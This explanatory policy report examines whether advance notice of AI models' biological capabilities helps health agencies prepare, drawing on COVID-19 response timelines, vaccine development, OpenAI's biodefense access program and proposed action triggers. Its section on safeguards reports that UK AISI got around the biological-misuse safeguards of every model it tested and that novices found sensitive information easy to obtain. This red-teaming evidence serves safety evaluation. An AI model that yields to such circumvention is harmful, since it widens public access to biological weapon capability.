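The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has shared its test results mainly within the British government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff of about 100 includes public health researchers and weapons inspectors, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They could explain results to health officials in terms the officials can use, but neither source identifies the health bodies that receive results.

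Some warnings reach officials through personal contacts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, reports in its *2025 in Review* that it gave a national security briefing on what the models could do and briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards. OpenAI has also briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

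A briefing can happen within days, but only if there are staff to receive it. About 30 people worked on the White House's biosecurity team at the end of the Biden administration. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The administration also closed the White House's pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August, the administration was reportedly starting a new effort that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. That effort could provide the link that AI testers and health agencies now lack, but in September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still called for the White House to rebuild its capacity.

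### What the tests can tell a health agency

UK AISI's question set covers general biology, experiment design and laboratory techniques. It also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot experiments. A model first outscored biologists with PhDs on the question set in 2024, and later models have scored far higher than the biologists.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the model scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge tests. It scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, on questions that only a handful of specialists can answer. SecureBio's scientists found that the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgment.

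Developers had concluded earlier that their models might be dangerous in biology. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Two months later OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, its first model in that category. Both companies acted as a precaution, and neither had established that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

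*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) provides more direct evidence from experiments with novices. Novices who used AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as a control group. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so novices could become more dangerous after a release by learning to use the same model better.

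Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a written test can't measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that UK AISI found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure when they used models as when they used only the internet. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard exercise with bacteria, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The researchers note that such studies can take months to plan and run.

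A 30-day review before release is therefore long enough for question sets and computer-based tasks, but usually too short for a new laboratory trial. Officials would have to use trials of older models to estimate what the new one lets people do. Even after an excellent trial, a health agency would not know which disease to prepare for, because a finding such as "novices make fewer mistakes" is too general.

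### How long preparation takes

Health agencies can do a few useful things within days. The dates in the table come mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had emergency powers and plenty of money, so agencies may find it hard to match that speed after a warning about an AI model. The virus's genome became public on 11 January 2020.

| Action | Time needed | Example | Must officials know the disease? |
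|---|---|---|---|
| Brief officials; alert doctors and laboratories | Days | The CDC alerted US doctors on 8 January 2020, eight days after news of the first cases in Wuhan | No, but a vague alert is much less useful |
| Check stockpiles and move supplies | Days to weeks | The US stockpile has packages meant to arrive within 12 hours of a decision to send them | No |
| Introduce a new diagnostic test | Weeks to months | The CDC's test received US authorization 24 days after the genome came out, but faulty kits delayed wide use for weeks | Yes |
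| Expand wastewater monitoring | Months | The CDC launched a national system in September 2020, about eight months after the genome came out | Usually |
| Make more protective masks | Months | 3M doubled its output of respirators in about two months, using spare capacity | No |
| Develop a vaccine | Months to years | Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after the genome came out | Yes |
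| Develop a drug | Months to years | Pfizer's antiviral pill received US authorization after 23 months | Yes |
| Improve indoor air | Years | A US engineering society published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings in July 2023 | No |

With 30 days' notice but no specific disease to prepare for, a health agency could check the expiry dates on its stocks of masks, antibiotics and antivirals, update its list of laboratory contacts, and rehearse the approval process for an emergency test. It could also ask hospitals to report unusual clusters of illness sooner. These steps are cheap and would help in a natural outbreak too. A nationwide alert to doctors would be a mistake at this stage, because they would have no symptoms to look for and might pay less attention to the next alert.

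Detection equipment takes longer to change. Officials in the Department of Homeland Security's science branch said in September that new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). A test for one known virus is fairly cheap to run on every wastewater sample. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal something unexpected, but it costs more, and analysts have to distinguish a new threat from the many harmless microbes in sewage.

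Health agencies may have more time to respond than software makers. A cyberattack can follow within hours of attackers getting a capable model, but a biological attack would still require materials, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that AI hasn't removed these barriers. They give defenders extra time, but nobody can reliably estimate how much, and a health agency might not know that an attacker had started work.

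### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the British government and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, promoted the 100 Days Mission. Its international target is to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. There are similar targets for tests and treatments.

The COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but 326 days is more than three times the 100-day target. Flu vaccines can be quicker because manufacturers already make a new version every year. In 2009, US regulators approved vaccines against a new pandemic flu about five months after scientists identified the virus, still well over the target.

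Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows which parts took so long:

- Day 2: Moderna and US government scientists finish the design.
- Day 65: the first volunteer receives a dose.
- Day 198: the final large trial begins.
- Day 342: US regulators authorize the vaccine.

An AI model that designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two days. After the first 65 days, Moderna needed another 277 for trials, production and review. To meet the 100-day target, it would have had to finish that work in 35. AI could help with some of it, for example by choosing trial sites or analyzing results, but trial participants still need time to develop immunity and encounter the virus. A model might help more by designing candidate vaccines against whole families of viruses years in advance, so that scientists could complete early safety trials before an outbreak.

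Uganda's experience with Sudan virus shows that work done between outbreaks can save more time than any effort during one. The virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, had no approved vaccine when Uganda declared an outbreak in September 2022. Experimental doses arrived 79 days later, after the last patient had left the hospital. When the virus returned in January 2025, a vaccine trial began four days after Uganda declared the outbreak, because doses were already in the country and researchers had prepared. The trial didn't meet the 100-day target, because the vaccine was still experimental.

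The 100-day timeline for developing a vaccine begins once the threat is known. Advance notice that next month's AI model is better at virology doesn't start it, because vaccine makers still have no genome to work from.

### Why the cyber approach transfers poorly

When Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, the developers could change a few lines of code and distribute the fix to every user at almost no cost. A model that helps people with laboratory work usually doesn't reveal a comparable flaw for defenders to fix, but it may make a known danger available to more people.

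Even if a model identified a gap in people's immunity, nobody could patch it as they would software. A vaccine is the closest equivalent, but some people will respond poorly to it or refuse it. Vaccination also can't be reversed, as a faulty software update often can, so regulators rightly ask for much more testing before millions of people receive a vaccine.

Biological weaknesses are also harder to disclose than software flaws. Software flaws are usually disclosed within 90 days because a patch is expected by then, but a biological weakness might have no remedy even after ten years. Health agencies would need to restrict the details to a few scientists for a long time, and most hospitals would have to prepare without knowing them.

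The cyber approach works better when the weakness is in a product that defenders can change. Screening companies can update their software, and a laboratory can redesign a diagnostic test that misses a new variant. The United States already stores vaccine for some known diseases, such as smallpox. If testers found that a model mainly increased the risk from one of these diseases, then before the release officials could check the stocks and plan how to distribute them.

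### OpenAI's biodefense program

Developers also give some biosecurity defenders special access to models. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a biodefense summit in July 2025. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it launched Rosalind Biodefense.

The program sponsors access for vetted teams building tools for public health and biodefense. As OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains, universities, nonprofits, companies and government-affiliated groups from any country can apply. At the same time, OpenAI gave access to selected US and allied government teams with approved health or biodefense missions. The first participants had quite different plans:

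- Fourth Eon Biosecurity planned to test the model in software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was studying how AI could help it choose potential medical countermeasures and connect computer simulations with laboratory results.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and help characterize new threats.
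- CEPI received access for its work on the 100 Days Mission, including vaccines for the Ebola outbreak.

OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) describes the conditions for trusted access. Organizations must control who uses the model, and OpenAI can narrow or withdraw their access. For government teams, experts also review the scientific results. OpenAI doesn't allow dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible.

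This is defender-first access in a limited sense. Approved teams can use a model that the public can't, but OpenAI didn't tie their access to the release date of a more dangerous model. The advantage also depends on how much GPT-Rosalind adds beyond public models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already very good at biology.

OpenAI's two documents contain no evidence that Rosalind Biodefense has shortened a response to an outbreak. The participants describe what they hope to do, and six months would be very little time for a new countermeasure to get through trials anyway. OpenAI promises to measure the effects, including in preparedness exercises. A good first test would give two similar teams the same simulated outbreak, let only one use the model, and compare how long they take to produce a working diagnostic test. The test would also need to count the errors reviewers caught, since fixing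 a fast but unreliable design could take longer than the time it saved.

The plan is realistic about what a model can do. OpenAI writes that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and public trust, among other things. It also asks governments to pay for testing facilities and extra manufacturing capacity. These would probably do more for the 100 Days Mission than giving the same scientists a slightly better model.

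### Safeguards or slow investments

If most biological defenses take longer to prepare than the notice a developer is likely to give, one could argue that stronger safeguards and restricted access deserve more effort than early warnings to health agencies, because they keep the capability away from attackers for longer.

Safeguards can improve quickly. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to get around the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. But UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and some new models are less well protected than the best. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refused more than 90%. In the study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty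 getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Developers of closed models can also ban people who misuse them, as Anthropic did after five cases of biological misuse that Panjabi describes. Developers of open-weight models can't, so safeguards on closed models may protect the public only until an open-weight model is as capable. Strict safeguards can block vaccine researchers, who often need to ask about dangerous pathogens. These safeguards therefore work best alongside a program that gives those researchers access.

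The case for advance notice is strongest when there are many notices. Suppose developers release a stronger model every three months, and a hospital system needs 18 months to improve its ventilation. A single notice would come too late to prepare for the release it describes, but if the hospital system starts work in response, the new ventilation will be ready by the sixth release after that. Officials can also use a series of test results to see whether novices are getting better at physical laboratory work or only at answering questions, which should affect how much they spend and on what.

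*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), describes a strategy that combines prevention with investments in detection, readiness and response. Defenses that work against many diseases are especially attractive because officials don't have to guess which disease to prepare for. Masks and cleaner indoor air would be worth having even if no one ever used AI to make a weapon, so governments shouldn't wait for an alarming result from an AI model test before paying for them.

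Repeated notices can fail if nobody has decided what action should follow. Panjabi, who was the White House's top biosecurity official, recalls hearing in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. If the virus had begun spreading between people, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. His team had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would be the trigger for action. They compared nearby emergency-room data with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual and decided not to alert the president.

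He wants similar triggers for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced training used a model to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Another is a dangerous AI-generated sequence appearing in an order to a DNA company or in an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He pairs these triggers with actions such as independent testing before release, ways to trace AI-generated designs, and wider screening.

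These triggers are sensible, but his actions mostly concern AI developers and DNA suppliers, and health agencies need their own actions. For example, a laboratory trial showing that novices with AI did as well as trained technicians could trigger an order for masks and funding for wastewater sequencing. Congress or the health department would have to approve the budget beforehand, because otherwise the argument over who pays could last longer than the advance warning.

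AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It covers biosecurity and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. According to Panjabi, however, it leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. A company can reasonably decide when to delay its own model, but it has no way of knowing how many masks a state has in storage or how long the state's laboratories need to introduce a new test.
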